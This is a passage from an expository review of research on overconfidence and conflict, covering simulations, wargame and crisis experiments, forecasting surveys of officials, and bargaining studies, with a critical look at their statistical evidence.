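*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) tested overconfidence in a simulation where states conquer one another's land. Fifty states share a grid of 900 provinces and collect resources from the provinces they hold. Each state sees its neighbours' resources correctly but multiplies its own by a confidence factor, which is 1 for an unbiased state and higher for an overconfident one. It estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour and attacks the one against which its estimated chance is highest, if that chance is above one half. The states' true resources determine each side's odds of winning the war, and the winner takes a province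 from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent but keep its confidence factor.

The typical state was unbiased at the start, but the survivors were usually overconfident by the end. Johnson and colleagues repeated the simulation with 162 combinations of settings, varying the size and edges of the map, the number of states, how strongly superior resources determined the outcome of a war, and how widely confidence varied at the start. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 in every combination, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09, but states with extremely high factors did poorly.

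In the simulation, overconfident states fight more wars, and many of these states are destroyed. A few win several times in a row, and the land they gain gives them the resources to win again. Johnson and colleagues compare fighting more wars to buying more lottery tickets. Unbiased states more often fight only when a stronger neighbour attacks them, and they gradually lose their land. Overconfident states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, which forces it to divide its defences. Most runs end with one state controlling the whole map, so the simulation is better evidence about which kind of state is likely to survive to the end than about what is good for a typical state.

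The result also depends on how good the odds have to look before a state will attack. If every state waits for much better than even odds, unbiased states pass up wars they would probably win, and overconfidence becomes even more useful. If states will attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states do best.

In all of those 162 combinations, the winner took a province from the loser, and fighting destroyed nothing. Johnson and colleagues then made each side lose resources in proportion to what the enemy had committed to the war. As this proportion rose, the median confidence factor fell, and overconfident states prevailed only while the proportion was fairly low. This limit is important because both sides suffer losses in real wars.

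In this model, a state that is attacked cannot avoid war by making an offer, so overconfidence on one side is enough to start a war. In Johnson and Fowler's model, by contrast, fighting requires mutual optimism.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish overconfidence from aggression, which they define as a willingness to attack whether or not one expects to win. They argue that overconfidence is the better strategy because an overconfident state still avoids opponents it thinks are too strong. But overconfident states do better in their simulation because they attack more often. A state with a confidence factor of 2 will attack neighbours with up to twice its resources. A state with accurate beliefs that was willing to take the same risks would fight the same wars and do equally well.

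### When accurate players back down

In both of these models, overconfidence has its effect without anyone else noticing it. Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, consider what happens when opponents can see it. All their players are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning any fight. Suppose the winner gets 6, the loser gets 3, and fighting takes 2 from each. If only one player is willing to fight, that player gets 6 and the other gets 3, with nothing deducted. If neither is willing, both get 3.

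A calibrated player who meets an opponent determined to fight can expect 2.5 from fighting back (the average of 6 and 3, less 2) and 3 from yielding, so it yields. But a player who puts its own chance of winning above two-thirds will fight whatever the other does, because it expects more than 3 even from a contested fight. A calibrated opponent who sees this will yield, and the overconfident player gets 6 without a fight. A mildly overconfident player, who puts its chance at 60 percent, would still yield to a determined opponent.

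When two very overconfident players meet, they fight and get only 2.5 each on average. As such players become more common, they meet each other more often and eventually lose their advantage. With these payoffs, Gannon and Zhang's formula implies that the advantage disappears when 75 to 86 percent of players are very overconfident, depending on how well the others avoid fights among themselves. Even at 75 percent, more than half of all meetings end in a fight. A population of calibrated players could avoid fighting altogether if one of each pair always gave way.

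The argument is weaker if players cannot see each other's confidence. Calibrated players can then do as well as overconfident ones by fighting some of the time and yielding the rest. Gannon and Zhang still conclude that most players will be overconfident, but this holds only if few players have exactly accurate beliefs. A population of only calibrated players who fight often enough also meets their conditions for an equilibrium. They add that overconfidence would die out if players who misjudged their own ability suffered greater losses from fighting, as might an army that prepared badly because it expected an easy victory.

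### Effort and duration

Overconfidence can also affect how hard players fight. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) studies contests in which each player's chance of winning depends on how much effort it spends relative to everyone else. Overconfident players think their effort counts for more than it does. In their model, when two players are equally able, greater overconfidence in either player reduces the effort of both.

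In a simple version, the prize is worth 100 and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Two unbiased players spend 25 each. If each believes its own effort counts double, they spend about 22 each, because each thinks it is well ahead and has less to gain by trying harder.

The effect can reverse when there are more than two players. Five unbiased players would spend 16 each in the same contest, but five who think their effort counts double would spend about 22 each, or 111 in total, on a prize worth 100. With four rivals, no player feels safely ahead, so those who overrate their effort think it is worth spending more.

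Other conflicts are wars of attrition, in which both sides bear losses until one gives up and the other takes the prize. In *Overconfidence and conflict*, Menuet and Sekeris (2021) found that overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of conflict, although overconfident players are more likely to start one and stay in it longer. Overconfidence is also neither necessary nor sufficient for fighting in the other models. Johnson and Fowler's unbiased players sometimes fight because they misjudge each other, and Gannon and Zhang's overconfident players take the prize from calibrated ones without a fight.

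Menuet and Sekeris found that as overconfidence increases, a war of attrition can get longer and then shorter. In an earlier version of the model, *Uncertainty, Overconfidence, and War*, each side uses what happens during the fighting to judge how ready the other is to surrender. This suggests one way the pattern could arise. Suppose a strong state would hold out for ten months and a weak one for six, so the war lasts six months. If the weak state slightly overrates itself and holds out for eight months, the war lasts eight. But if the weak state is so overconfident that the strong state thinks it will never surrender, the strong state may quit after two. The weak state then wins a short war, which fits Menuet and Sekeris's finding that a weaker but overconfident player can come out ahead.

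### From the models to real leaders

These researchers all assumed that some players were overconfident and worked out what would follow. Their models show that a harmful bias can survive competition, and how its effects change with the size of the prize, the losses from fighting and the number of rivals. The models cannot show that real leaders have this bias. Johnson and Fowler cite psychological evidence that most people overrate themselves, but they designed their model to explain that evidence, so the model's agreement with it is not an independent test.

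A better test is their prediction that people will be more biased when they know less about their opponents. If the prize is valuable enough compared with the cost of competing, knowing less should make people more overconfident. But the students in the Amazonian plant quiz knew little about each other and were still too pessimistic. This counts against the prediction, unless the students had too little to gain from competing.

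The historical record is also ambiguous evidence of overconfidence. Johnson and colleagues cite estimates that states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started after 1500, and most of those they started after 1945. But a state that judged its chances correctly, and attacked only when they were better than even, could still lose nearly half of its wars. Losing most of them suggests overconfidence more strongly, although a government may knowingly start a war it will probably lose if it thinks peace would be worse.

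The players in these models overrate their own strength. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* documents a different kind of overconfidence, since the officials it surveyed were overconfident about world affairs, despite having strong reasons to be accurate. Testing whether people overrate their own strength requires asking them, before they start fighting, how well they expect to do.

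## Wargame experiments with human players

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (*Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, 2006), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues asked 200 people how well they expected to do in a simulated conflict, then watched them play it. The players' expectations were too high on average, and those who started wars had higher expectations than those who did not. But the link between expectations and attacks was weak, and it is hard to separate from a difference between men and women.

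### The diamond game

The experimenters paired the players. Each player led a country in a dispute over diamonds with the other player's country, and the two had six rounds to settle it or fight. The experimenters paid the players for taking part, and the players knew the odds of winning a battle.

Before the game, each player predicted where they would finish among all 200, with 1 as the best place. The 200 places average 100.5, so unbiased predictions should average about the same, but the players' predictions averaged 72.3. Men predicted 56.5 on average and women 93.9, so nearly all of the overplacement came from the men.

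Players who predicted a better finish also tended to get a worse one. The weakest players may have overrated themselves most. But confidence could also have caused the low finishes, if confident players attacked more often and lost resources in the fighting.

The 2006 paper treats the players' optimism as an example of positive illusions, psychologists' term for flattering mistakes that mentally healthy people commonly make, such as overrating their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. Some biologists think these illusions evolved because they kept people fighting when they might otherwise have given up, or helped them bluff an opponent.

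War broke out in 47.8 percent of the games. Of the 184 players in the analysis of who started the wars, 47 made an unprovoked attack, meaning that they started a war before their opponent had used any violence. The attackers had predicted better finishes for themselves than the other 137 players did (*p* = 0.049). If confidence and attacking were unrelated, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the result is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

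The difference is also small. The *Z* of 1.97 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, so the players' predictions accounted for roughly 2 percent of the variation in who attacked. In a randomly chosen pair of one attacker and one non-attacker, the attacker would have predicted the better finish about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if predictions and attacks were unrelated.

Sex could explain some or all of this link between confidence and attacking. Men predicted better finishes than women and also attacked more often, so attackers as a group would look more confident even if confidence had no effect on whether anyone attacked. Judging by the averages, about 58 percent of the players were men. If three-quarters of the attackers were men, and attackers and non-attackers of the same sex made the same predictions, the attackers' average prediction would still be about nine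 places better than everyone else's. When the researchers analyzed men and women separately, they found no significant link between confidence and attacking in either group.

There could still have been a link. Each group was smaller than the whole sample, so a weak effect would have been harder to detect. Men might also attack more partly because they are more confident, in which case comparing men only with other men would hide some of the effect. Alternatively, men might attack more for some other reason and also rate themselves more highly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

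### Hormones and narcissism

Players with more testosterone expected to do better, but the researchers did not find this link among men alone or women alone. A second paper, *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), found that testosterone was also linked to attacking. Men had about five times as much testosterone as women and attacked much more often, so the two were bound to be correlated, and McDermott and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of testosterone was hard to separate from other differences between the sexes. The men were also more likely to lose the fights they got into.

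In a third paper, *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression*, McIntyre, Barrett and colleagues (2007) looked for signs of the effects of hormones before birth by comparing the lengths of players' index and ring fingers. A relatively short index finger is more typical of men. Players with relatively short index fingers were more likely to make unprovoked attacks, even after the researchers controlled for sex.

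Narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance, had a much larger effect among the men. Highly narcissistic men had more than ten times the odds of attacking. For example, if one in ten of the other men attacked, ten times the odds would mean that slightly more than half of the narcissistic men did. But a narcissist might attack because he expects to win or because he hates giving way, so this result could reflect either overconfidence or aggression. McIntyre and colleagues found no evidence that narcissism explained why men attacked more than women. Two of their other measures, stress and a preference for social hierarchy, were related to attacking in ways they had not predicted.

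All three papers most likely describe the same wargame, because they share some authors and the player counts are close, with 176 in the finger-length paper and 186 in the testosterone paper. If so, agreement between them would not show that the result holds for a new group of players.

### From a ranking to a chance of winning

A player who expects to finish 72nd out of 200 expects to do better than about 64 percent of the others. If we treat this as the chance of beating a random opponent, two average players' estimates add up to 1.28. If each player lost the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, these estimates would rule out a deal. Two average men's estimates would add up to 1.44, and two average women's to 1.07.

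But players were predicting their rank among the 200, not whether they would beat their opponent. Two players who settled early and avoided the costs of war might both finish near the top, so both could sensibly predict a good finish without disagreeing. A player might also expect to do well because she thought she was a good negotiator, which would be a reason to avoid war. And because the players knew the odds in battle, their high expectations may have had little to do with how they thought a battle would go.

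*Overconfidence in Wargames* also compares individual players, whereas mutual optimism is a property of a pair. If mutual optimism causes war, war should be most common when two optimists meet. To test this, the researchers would have had to add up the two players' predictions in each pair and compare the totals for pairs that fought and pairs that settled. It would also matter whether one optimist was enough to start a war, as on the simulated map, or whether it took two, as in Johnson and Fowler's model.

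Treating the players as separate individuals is also a problem, because a player can make an unprovoked attack only if the opponent has not already struck. The 184 players make up 92 pairs, and a war rate of 47.8 percent would mean that 44 of these pairs fought. If so, about 41 of the 137 players counted as non-attackers had been attacked first. Some of them might have been as confident as their opponents and as ready to attack a round later, which could have made the link with confidence look weaker than it was. However, the usual significance test assumes that players behave independently of one another, and a barely significant result may no longer be significant after correcting for dependence between opponents.

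### Attacking out of fear

A player can make an unprovoked attack because he expects to be attacked. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, studied this motive with a game in which nobody can gain money by attacking. In an earlier version of the game, two strangers each had 1,500 yen and a button. Pressing the button cost the player 100 yen and the other player 1,000 yen, and whoever pressed first disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

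Almost half of the players pressed the button when both players in a pair had a working one, but only one of 26 did when the other player's button didn't work. Players with the only working button had nothing to fear from the other player, so the difference suggests that most people who attacked in the two-button game did so to protect themselves.

Their fear was reasonable. Suppose a player would be quicker half the time if both pressed. With these payments, pressing is the better choice if the other player is more than about 18 percent likely to press, and the real figure was close to 50 percent. Mifune and colleagues then ran the game with 176 Japanese students, who started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose only 500. This raised the break-even point to one in three. Only 19 percent of the students pressed the button, so most of those who did would have kept more money on average by waiting.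 They may have overestimated the danger, or wanted to hurt the other player. Someone who attacks because he wrongly expects to be attacked has misjudged his opponent's intentions, but he need not be overconfident or aggressive.

The sex difference also appeared in this game, where 30 percent of men and 5 percent of women pressed the button. Overconfidence about winning can have little effect here, although a player who overrates his own speed will think pressing is worthwhile at a lower level of danger. So men's higher opinion of themselves may not be the only cause of the sex difference in the diamond game.

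*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* describes another experiment with the button game, in which 57 percent of players pressed the button when both players could, and 32 percent pressed it when only they could. Fear does not explain the attacks in the second case, because the other player could not hurt them. The researchers also tried a version with a second button, which people seem to have used to protect their own money. When both players could act, 46 percent chose this button and 13 percent attacked. When only one could, 17 percent attacked, which was not significantly different. In this version, the threat of attack made people protect themselves instead of striking first.

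Fear might also have hidden part of the effect of confidence in the diamond game. A player who attacked first because she thought her opponent was stronger would probably not have predicted a high finish for herself. If some of the 47 attackers were like this, they would have lowered the attackers' average confidence, and the link between confidence and attacking among the other players could have been stronger than it looked.

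McDermott and Cowden (2001), in *The effects of uncertainty and sex in a crisis simulation game*, looked for a spiral in which hostility and weapons buying increase each other. They had 100 players lead countries in a dispute over an island with newly discovered oil. Over four rounds, players bought weapons, exchanged messages and rated how hostile and trustworthy they and their opponents were. Players who acquired more weapons were also more hostile, and men armed and attacked much more than women did. But men played only against men, so some of them may have been responding to a more threatening opponent.

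In the same game, McDermott and Cowden varied players' certainty about their opponent's forces and found no effect on how much players armed or how often they attacked. This result does not fit well with theories in which private information about strength causes war. But the experiment had only 50 pairs and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Uncertainty also makes some players more hopeful and others more cautious, so the two reactions might have cancelled out.

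### Three crises on paper

People in a competitive game may attack simply because they think the point is to win. This was one reason why the researchers moved to more realistic decisions in a later study. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), in *Dead Certain*, asked 130 men at a Californian university, most of them students, to imagine being president of the United States. Each man read about three crises:

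- Palestinian hijackers had forced an airliner with Israeli and American passengers to land in Saudi Arabia.
- The Taliban were advancing on Kabul while many American troops were still tied down in Iraq.
- A newly elected socialist leader in Latin America had nationalised American companies.

In every crisis the men could give way, negotiate or use force. In the Latin American crisis, for instance, they could accept the nationalisation and cut diplomatic ties, seek compensation for the companies, or help a local military leader stage a coup. They were told there was no right answer. After choosing, each man rated from 0 to 10 how likely his policy was to succeed.

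Negotiation was the most common choice in all three crises. About 42 percent of the men chose force in the hijacking and 43 percent in Afghanistan, but only 17 percent did in Latin America. Johnson and colleagues calculated each man's aggression score by adding one point each time he gave way, two each time he negotiated and three each time he used force. His confidence score was the sum of his three ratings.

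Johnson and colleagues found that more confident men tended to choose more forceful policies (Kendall's tau = 0.19). When two men were compared, leaving ties aside, the more confident one had chosen the more forceful policies about 60 percent of the time. The correlation was similar in Afghanistan (0.17) and Latin America (0.18), but weaker and not significant in the hijacking (0.07). Scores on a general optimism questionnaire did not predict the men's choices.

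The study included only men, so sex could not explain the correlation between confidence and force, but politics might. Republicans were more confident than Democrats and chose more forceful policies. The correlation was 0.05 among the 55 Democrats and 0.04 among the 19 Republicans. Only the 33 independents showed a clear link, at 0.33. Much of the overall correlation could therefore come from the difference between the two parties.

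Johnson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that confidence matters independently of politics. When they controlled for how liberal or conservative each man was, along with nine personality measures, confidence still predicted forceful choices. When they instead controlled for party, which limited the analysis to 67 Democrats and Republicans, the estimated effect hardly changed but was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The effect may have been real and the sample too small, but this is uncertain because the simple correlations within both parties are so close to zero.

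*Dead Certain* measures confidence rather than overconfidence, as Johnson and colleagues point out. Nobody can know whether a rescue of the imaginary passengers would have worked, so a man who gave it 9 out of 10 may have been right. The study also had no opponent with expectations of his own, so it cannot test mutual optimism. It can show only whether people who favour force are more confident that their policy will succeed.

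Even this comparison is difficult, because success may mean something different for each policy. A raid succeeds if it frees the hostages, but success is harder to define for a president who lets another country seize American companies. A player might give way because he thinks nothing will work, and then rate his policy low. That rating would reflect his view of the crisis, and we could not infer from it how he would have rated the chances of an attack.

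The men rated their policy after choosing it, so they may have become more confident in order to justify their decision. Johnson and colleagues reply that this would raise everyone's confidence, whatever they chose. But people may feel a greater need to justify bombing than negotiating, in which case choosing to bomb would raise their confidence more.

### The cost hypothesis

Johnson and colleagues discuss a rival explanation that they call the cost hypothesis. An attack can cost more than a negotiation, so people may need to be more confident of success before they attack. Suppose success is worth 100 to a president, attacking costs 60, negotiating costs 10, and failure brings nothing. An attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, while negotiation is worthwhile above 10 percent. Presidents who attack will therefore be more confident on average than presidents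 who negotiate, even if all judge their chances perfectly.

In this example confidence does affect the decision, since a less confident president would not attack. But under the cost hypothesis, the correlation gives no reason to infer a bias. The men in *Dead Certain* might have weighed the odds sensibly and required better odds before they used force.

Johnson and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that giving way or negotiating may indirectly lead to losses as great as those from fighting. That could be true of some crises. But they designed the attack options to be risky, with potentially heavy losses, so that nobody would choose them lightly, and the men very likely noticed the risk.

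They also ask why, if cost explains the correlation, it should be stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. But it was not stronger among Republicans, since both correlations were close to zero in their own figures. The cost hypothesis could also explain why Republicans were more confident overall, because they chose the costlier policies more often.

The study's best evidence that party affects confidence comes from men who chose the same policy in the same crisis. Republicans were more confident than Democrats in all but one comparison, although none of the differences was significant. The policy's cost could not easily explain these differences, since both groups had chosen the same policy. Cost might still affect confidence, but testing that would require comparing men of the same party who chose different policies.

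The closest available test of the cost hypothesis is the correlation between confidence and choosing force within each party. If people need more confidence to choose force, the two should be correlated among both Democrats and Republicans. The correlations are near zero, which counts against the hypothesis. But they also count against the claim that confidence makes people choose force, so Johnson and colleagues cannot use them to reject only the cost hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that some people believe force usually works, so they choose it more often and expect it to succeed. This would fit the study's finding that men who thought sending more troops to Iraq would improve security there also made more forceful choices in the imaginary crises.

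A better experiment would ask people to rate all three policies before choosing one. Researchers could then see whether those who attacked had rated attacking unusually highly, or had rated it about the same as everyone else and chosen it anyway. Researchers would learn even more by changing people's confidence directly, or by designing a game that separates their beliefs from their willingness to attack.

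### Do officials make better judges?

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives some reason to doubt that people who decide whether countries go to war have learned to judge their chances better than students do. Friedman gave 775 people recruited online the same survey he had given officials at the US National War College, and the two groups were about equally overconfident. The officials were considerably more overconfident than members of the public in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. When the project's forecasters gave an event a 95 percent chance, it happened about 85 percent of the time.

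The bias appeared in all nineteen groups that took the survey, among soldiers and civilians, Americans and other nationalities, and men and women. In the diamond game, by contrast, men overplaced themselves much more than women, but the survey measured excessive certainty rather than overplacement.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. A person who knows nothing and always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. An answer of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Only 57 percent of the statements that officials rated at 90 percent were true, so those answers scored about 0.35 on average, worse than if the officials had answered 50 percent every time.

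The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. They had some relevant knowledge, since they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their excessive certainty cancelled out its benefit. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some officials answered in words instead, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false, so the problem was not that they were unused to expressing their views in numbers.

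Most of the questions were about existing facts, whereas a general deciding whether to attack has to predict the future. The officials were more overconfident when forecasting, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

A short warning made officials' probability estimates more accurate. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they began, which took them two minutes on average. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. He advises officials who think an outcome is likely to put its chance closer to 60 percent than 90. If two opposing commanders followed this advice and each lowered their estimated chance of winning from 90 percent to 60, the sum of their estimates would fall from 1.8 to 1.2, just low enough for a settlement if each expected to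 lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. But the officials took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement would last or whether it would change a decision to fight.

Officials do much better in some of their real work. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were underconfident, since events they called likely happened more often than their estimates implied. A study of 199 American intelligence judgments about nuclear weapons found considerable overconfidence at first and better judgments later. The analysts in both studies were writing reports for their governments rather than answering a survey in a few minutes, which may explain much of the difference.

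Friedman replies that quick impressions still matter, because they influence later analysis and because leaders often have to decide in a hurry. He cites senior members of George W. Bush's administration, who made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that the American military could easily stabilise the country. Governments also make many of these decisions in groups. Discussion can correct a mistake when members know different things, but it can make a shared view more extreme when they already agree. The men in *Dead Certain* made their decisions alone at a desk and were not allowed to talk.

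## Experiments that change confidence or information

A correlation between confidence and attacking, like the weak one in the 2006 wargame, doesn't show which came first, because people who already want to attack may talk themselves into feeling confident.

People's beliefs tend to follow their interests. In *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, Andreoni and Madoff (2007) had 80 American students act out a lawsuit between a brother and a sister over $400,000 of their late mother's money, with roles assigned at random. Before negotiating, the students guessed how a judge would rule. Those playing the brother thought on average that he would get about $260,000, while those playing the sister thought he would get about $100,000. They had all read about the same case, so the gap very likely came from the side they were on. A player who has decided to attack may judge the odds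 with the same bias.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing people's confidence in a way unrelated to what those people want, then observing what they do.

### Making both partners confident

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, used coloured balls to change participants' confidence. They recruited 298 people in France, mostly students, and paired those with similar scores on a short general-knowledge quiz. Both members of each pair then answered 30 more questions, and every right answer added money to a joint prize. The computer multiplied the prize by a random factor so players could not work out from its size how well their partner had done.

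Each player then privately saw a ball that the computer had drawn from an urn. If she had outscored her partner, the urn held 15 green balls and 5 red ones. If her partner had outscored her, it held 5 green and 15 red. The players knew this, so a green ball was evidence that a player had outscored her partner, though the color was misleading a quarter of the time. A player who had thought she and her partner were equally likely to have scored higher should put her own chance at 75 percent after a green ball and 25 percent after a red one.

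If both partners saw green, their estimates should therefore add up to about 1.5. Neither has made a mistake, just as Alice and Bob made none when they both rolled a five, so Soldà and colleagues call their players highly confident rather than overconfident.

The partners then had to agree on who got 70 percent of the prize and who got 30 percent. Each began by claiming a share. If both claimed the larger one, they had three minutes to argue in a chat window, but were not allowed to reveal the colour of their ball. After that, the prize shrank steadily and reached zero in 30 seconds.

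Only 9 of the 149 pairs agreed at once. Another 54 settled during the chat, and 64 settled after the prize began to shrink, most of them right away. The other 22 pairs lost everything. Pairs in which both partners had seen green did much worse than the rest.

| Balls the partners saw | Pairs | Average share of the original prize | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both green | 23 | 27% each | 46% |
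| One green, one red | 102 | 44% (green) and 36% (red) | 20% |
| Both red | 24 | 39% each | 22% |

People who did better on the quiz saw green more often, so the colour of the ball partly reflected ability. Soldà and colleagues knew who had done better and controlled for it, so the remaining differences in colour were due to luck. They estimated that every 10 percentage points added to a pair's combined confidence destroyed about another 4 percent of the prize, with a plausible range from less than 1 percent to nearly 8. The estimate was slightly smaller among pairs that reached a deal, so confidence seems to have delayed some agreements as well as prevented others.

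The confident players were also more likely to claim in their first message to their partner that they deserved the larger share, or to insist that they would not back down.

Doubtful players received more of the prize than confident players when their partner was confident, at 36 percent compared with 27. When their partner was doubtful, confident players received slightly more, at 44 percent compared with 39. Gannon and Zhang's model has the same pattern, although the players in this experiment could not see each other's confidence directly.

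Soldà and colleagues emphasise instead that when one partner was more confident than the other, the confident one took the larger share of what was left. They argue that overconfidence survives because people care about doing better than the person they are dealing with. But a doubter who gets 36 percent of one prize is still better off than a confident player who gets 27 percent of another prize of the same size. If types spread according to their total gains, as in Johnson and Fowler's model, the averages in the table imply that confidence would stop spreading once about 37 percent of players had it.

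*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021) reports an experiment at the University of Lausanne that used quiz difficulty to change students' confidence, relying on the pattern that Moore and Healy had described. The researchers gave an easy quiz to 94 students and a hard one to 96, almost all in groups of 24. On average, students who took the easy quiz placed themselves about two ranks too high in their group, and those who took the hard quiz placed themselves between one and two ranks too low.

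Colzani and Santos-Pinto then paired the students at random. A pair bargained over 39 Swiss francs if its average rank was in the better half of the group, and over 20 francs if not. The partners had ten minutes to exchange whatever offers they liked, and got nothing if they failed to agree.

After the easy quiz, 7 of 47 pairs failed to agree (15 percent), compared with 2 of 48 after the hard quiz (4 percent). The difference is large, but it is based on nine failures and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.076). All seven failures after the easy quiz were among the 25 pairs bargaining over 20 francs. The 22 pairs with 39 francs all agreed, and just over half of them split the money equally.

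The easy quiz may have changed more than confidence, for example by putting people in a better mood. Colzani and Santos-Pinto reply that if mood had caused the failures, most should have come after the hard quiz when only 20 francs were at stake, but just one of those 20 pairs failed.

It is harder to say what the partners still disagreed about. Before they bargained, Colzani and Santos-Pinto told them truthfully which of the two had done better, so unlike two French players with green balls, they could not both believe that they had done better. They could still disagree about how much better, and therefore about what each deserved. The shares that partners considered fair for themselves added up to an average of 116 percent after the easy quiz and 108 percent after the hard quiz.

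### Why confident partners fail to agree

Both results make sense if confidence raises the smallest share each partner will accept. In the no-deal inequality, that minimum depends on what a side expects to get by fighting. But in these experiments, a player who refused every deal got nothing, however well she had done on the quiz. If players cared only about money, they would prefer any share to none, and the bargaining range would cover the whole prize.

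The range can close only if players value refusing in itself. A player who is convinced she did better may prefer getting nothing to accepting a share she finds insulting. Suppose that after the easy quiz each partner would refuse any share below 11 francs. Together they need 22 francs, so they cannot agree on how to divide 20, but with 39 francs they have 17 to spare. If the hard quiz lowers each minimum to 6 francs, they can agree on how to divide either amount.

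The same reasoning applies to the French pairs. Suppose that players who saw green will refuse anything below 35 percent of the prize, while players who saw red will accept 25 percent. Then a pair fails to agree only when both players saw green, because neither will take the 30 percent share. This would explain why pairs with one red ball lost about as little as pairs with two.

This explanation of the Lausanne result works only if each partner's minimum is a fixed sum of money, not a percentage. If both insisted on 55 percent, 39 francs would be no easier to divide than 20. But when Colzani and Santos-Pinto asked the partners what was fair, their answers added up to almost the same percentage for both sums. The students must therefore have been more willing to accept less than they thought fair when there was more money to lose, as if each would give up only a fixed amount to avoid an unfair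 share.

Colzani and Santos-Pinto also report that pairs who took the easy quiz and bargained over 20 francs made the smallest concessions, giving up an average of 6 percent of the money from their opening proposals. But this average includes pairs that failed to agree, whose members were all counted as having conceded nothing. Without those pairs, the average would be 8 or 9 percent, about the same as after the hard quiz, so the low figure mostly reflects the failures to agree.

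They prefer an explanation from a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people value believing that they are able. A large sum suggests that both partners did well, so they can split it equally without losing face. When the sum is small, at least one of them probably did badly, and accepting the smaller share can feel like admitting to being the one who did.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of money from that of overconfidence, because the size of the sum depended on how well the pair had done on the quiz. After the easy quiz, students bargaining over 20 francs had overrated their rank by more than those bargaining over 39 (2.8 places compared with 1.2). Greater overconfidence could therefore explain the failures even if the amount of money made no difference. Tossing a coin to decide which pairs got the larger sum would have helped separate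 the two effects.

The French pairs' behavior has another possible explanation that does not involve pride. A player who sees a green ball has reason to think her partner saw a red one. The chance of this is 62.5 percent if she thought beforehand that they were equally likely to have done better. She may hold out because she expects a partner with a red ball to give way. Even once the prize starts to shrink, she gets more by waiting than by taking the smaller share at once, as long as her partner gives way within about 17 seconds. If both saw green, both may wait and lose much of the prize. Waiting is therefore similar to the gamble on a low offer in Slantchev and Tarar's model.

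Fey and Ramsay's rational players would become less confident as the argument went on, because a partner who keeps claiming the larger share for three minutes has probably seen green too. The players in the experiment may well have made this inference, but 86 of the 149 pairs still had not settled when the prize began to shrink.

### When the winner takes everything

Andreoni and Madoff changed how much their students' confidence affected the value of going to court, without trying to change the confidence itself. American judges can usually only uphold or cancel a disputed gift or will, whereas in many other lawsuits they can choose an amount in between. Andreoni and Madoff cite research in which courts had to resolve 40 percent of disputed wills in one county, compared with fewer than 8 percent of other civil cases. They suspected that the all-or-nothing rule makes optimism more damaging.

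In their example, the strength of the brother's case can be anything from 0 to 1, and an unbiased person would consider every value equally likely. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the brother wins all the money if his case is stronger than one half. Suppose each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of having the stronger case. Each then expects 60 percent of the money, and their expectations add up to 120 percent. If the judge instead divides the money in proportion to the strength of the case, each side expects only 55 percent, because even a win will usually bring less than the full amount, and their expectations add up to 110 percent. For a settlement to be possible, the combined costs of going to court would have to be at least 20 percent of the money under the first rule but only 10 percent under the second.

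Half of the student pairs negotiated under an all-or-nothing rule, and the other half under a rule that let the judge choose the amount. Each pair had 15 minutes to reach a settlement by chat. If they failed, they received what a real judge had decided after reading the case. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 5 of 20 pairs settled, compared with 10 of 20 when the judge could choose the amount.

Andreoni and Madoff report that this difference is significant at the 1 percent level, but their regression estimates it at 25 percentage points with a standard error of 15, which would not be significant even at the 5 percent level. The estimated effect is larger and clearer in most of the regressions that account for how much the two sides disagreed. It is also the opposite of what risk aversion would predict, since an all-or-nothing trial is a bigger gamble and risk-averse people should be keener to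 avoid it.

When the judge could choose the amount, students playing the brother expected $245,000 on average, and students playing the sister expected to keep $296,000. These expectations add up to 1.35 times the money in dispute, while going to court would have cost the two sides only a twentieth of it. At these averages, no settlement could have given both sides as much as they expected from court after costs, yet half the pairs settled. Some pairs must have disagreed less than the average, and others may have been unsure of their guesses or unwilling to risk going to court.

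The optimism was also less mutual than it looks. The judge would have given the brother $50,000 under the flexible rule and nothing under the other. Judged by those rulings, the brothers were far too optimistic, but the sisters were slightly too pessimistic about their own case. One side's overconfidence was enough to push the sum well above 1. (Another judge might have ruled differently, of course.)

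In Andreoni and Madoff's experiment, pairs who disagreed about whether the sister had put improper pressure on her mother were about 50 percentage points less likely to settle. But the experiment only measured this disagreement rather than varying it, so a wish to go to court could have caused the disagreement. The experiment is better evidence that the same optimism does more harm when the winner takes everything.

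### Secret costs and public boasts

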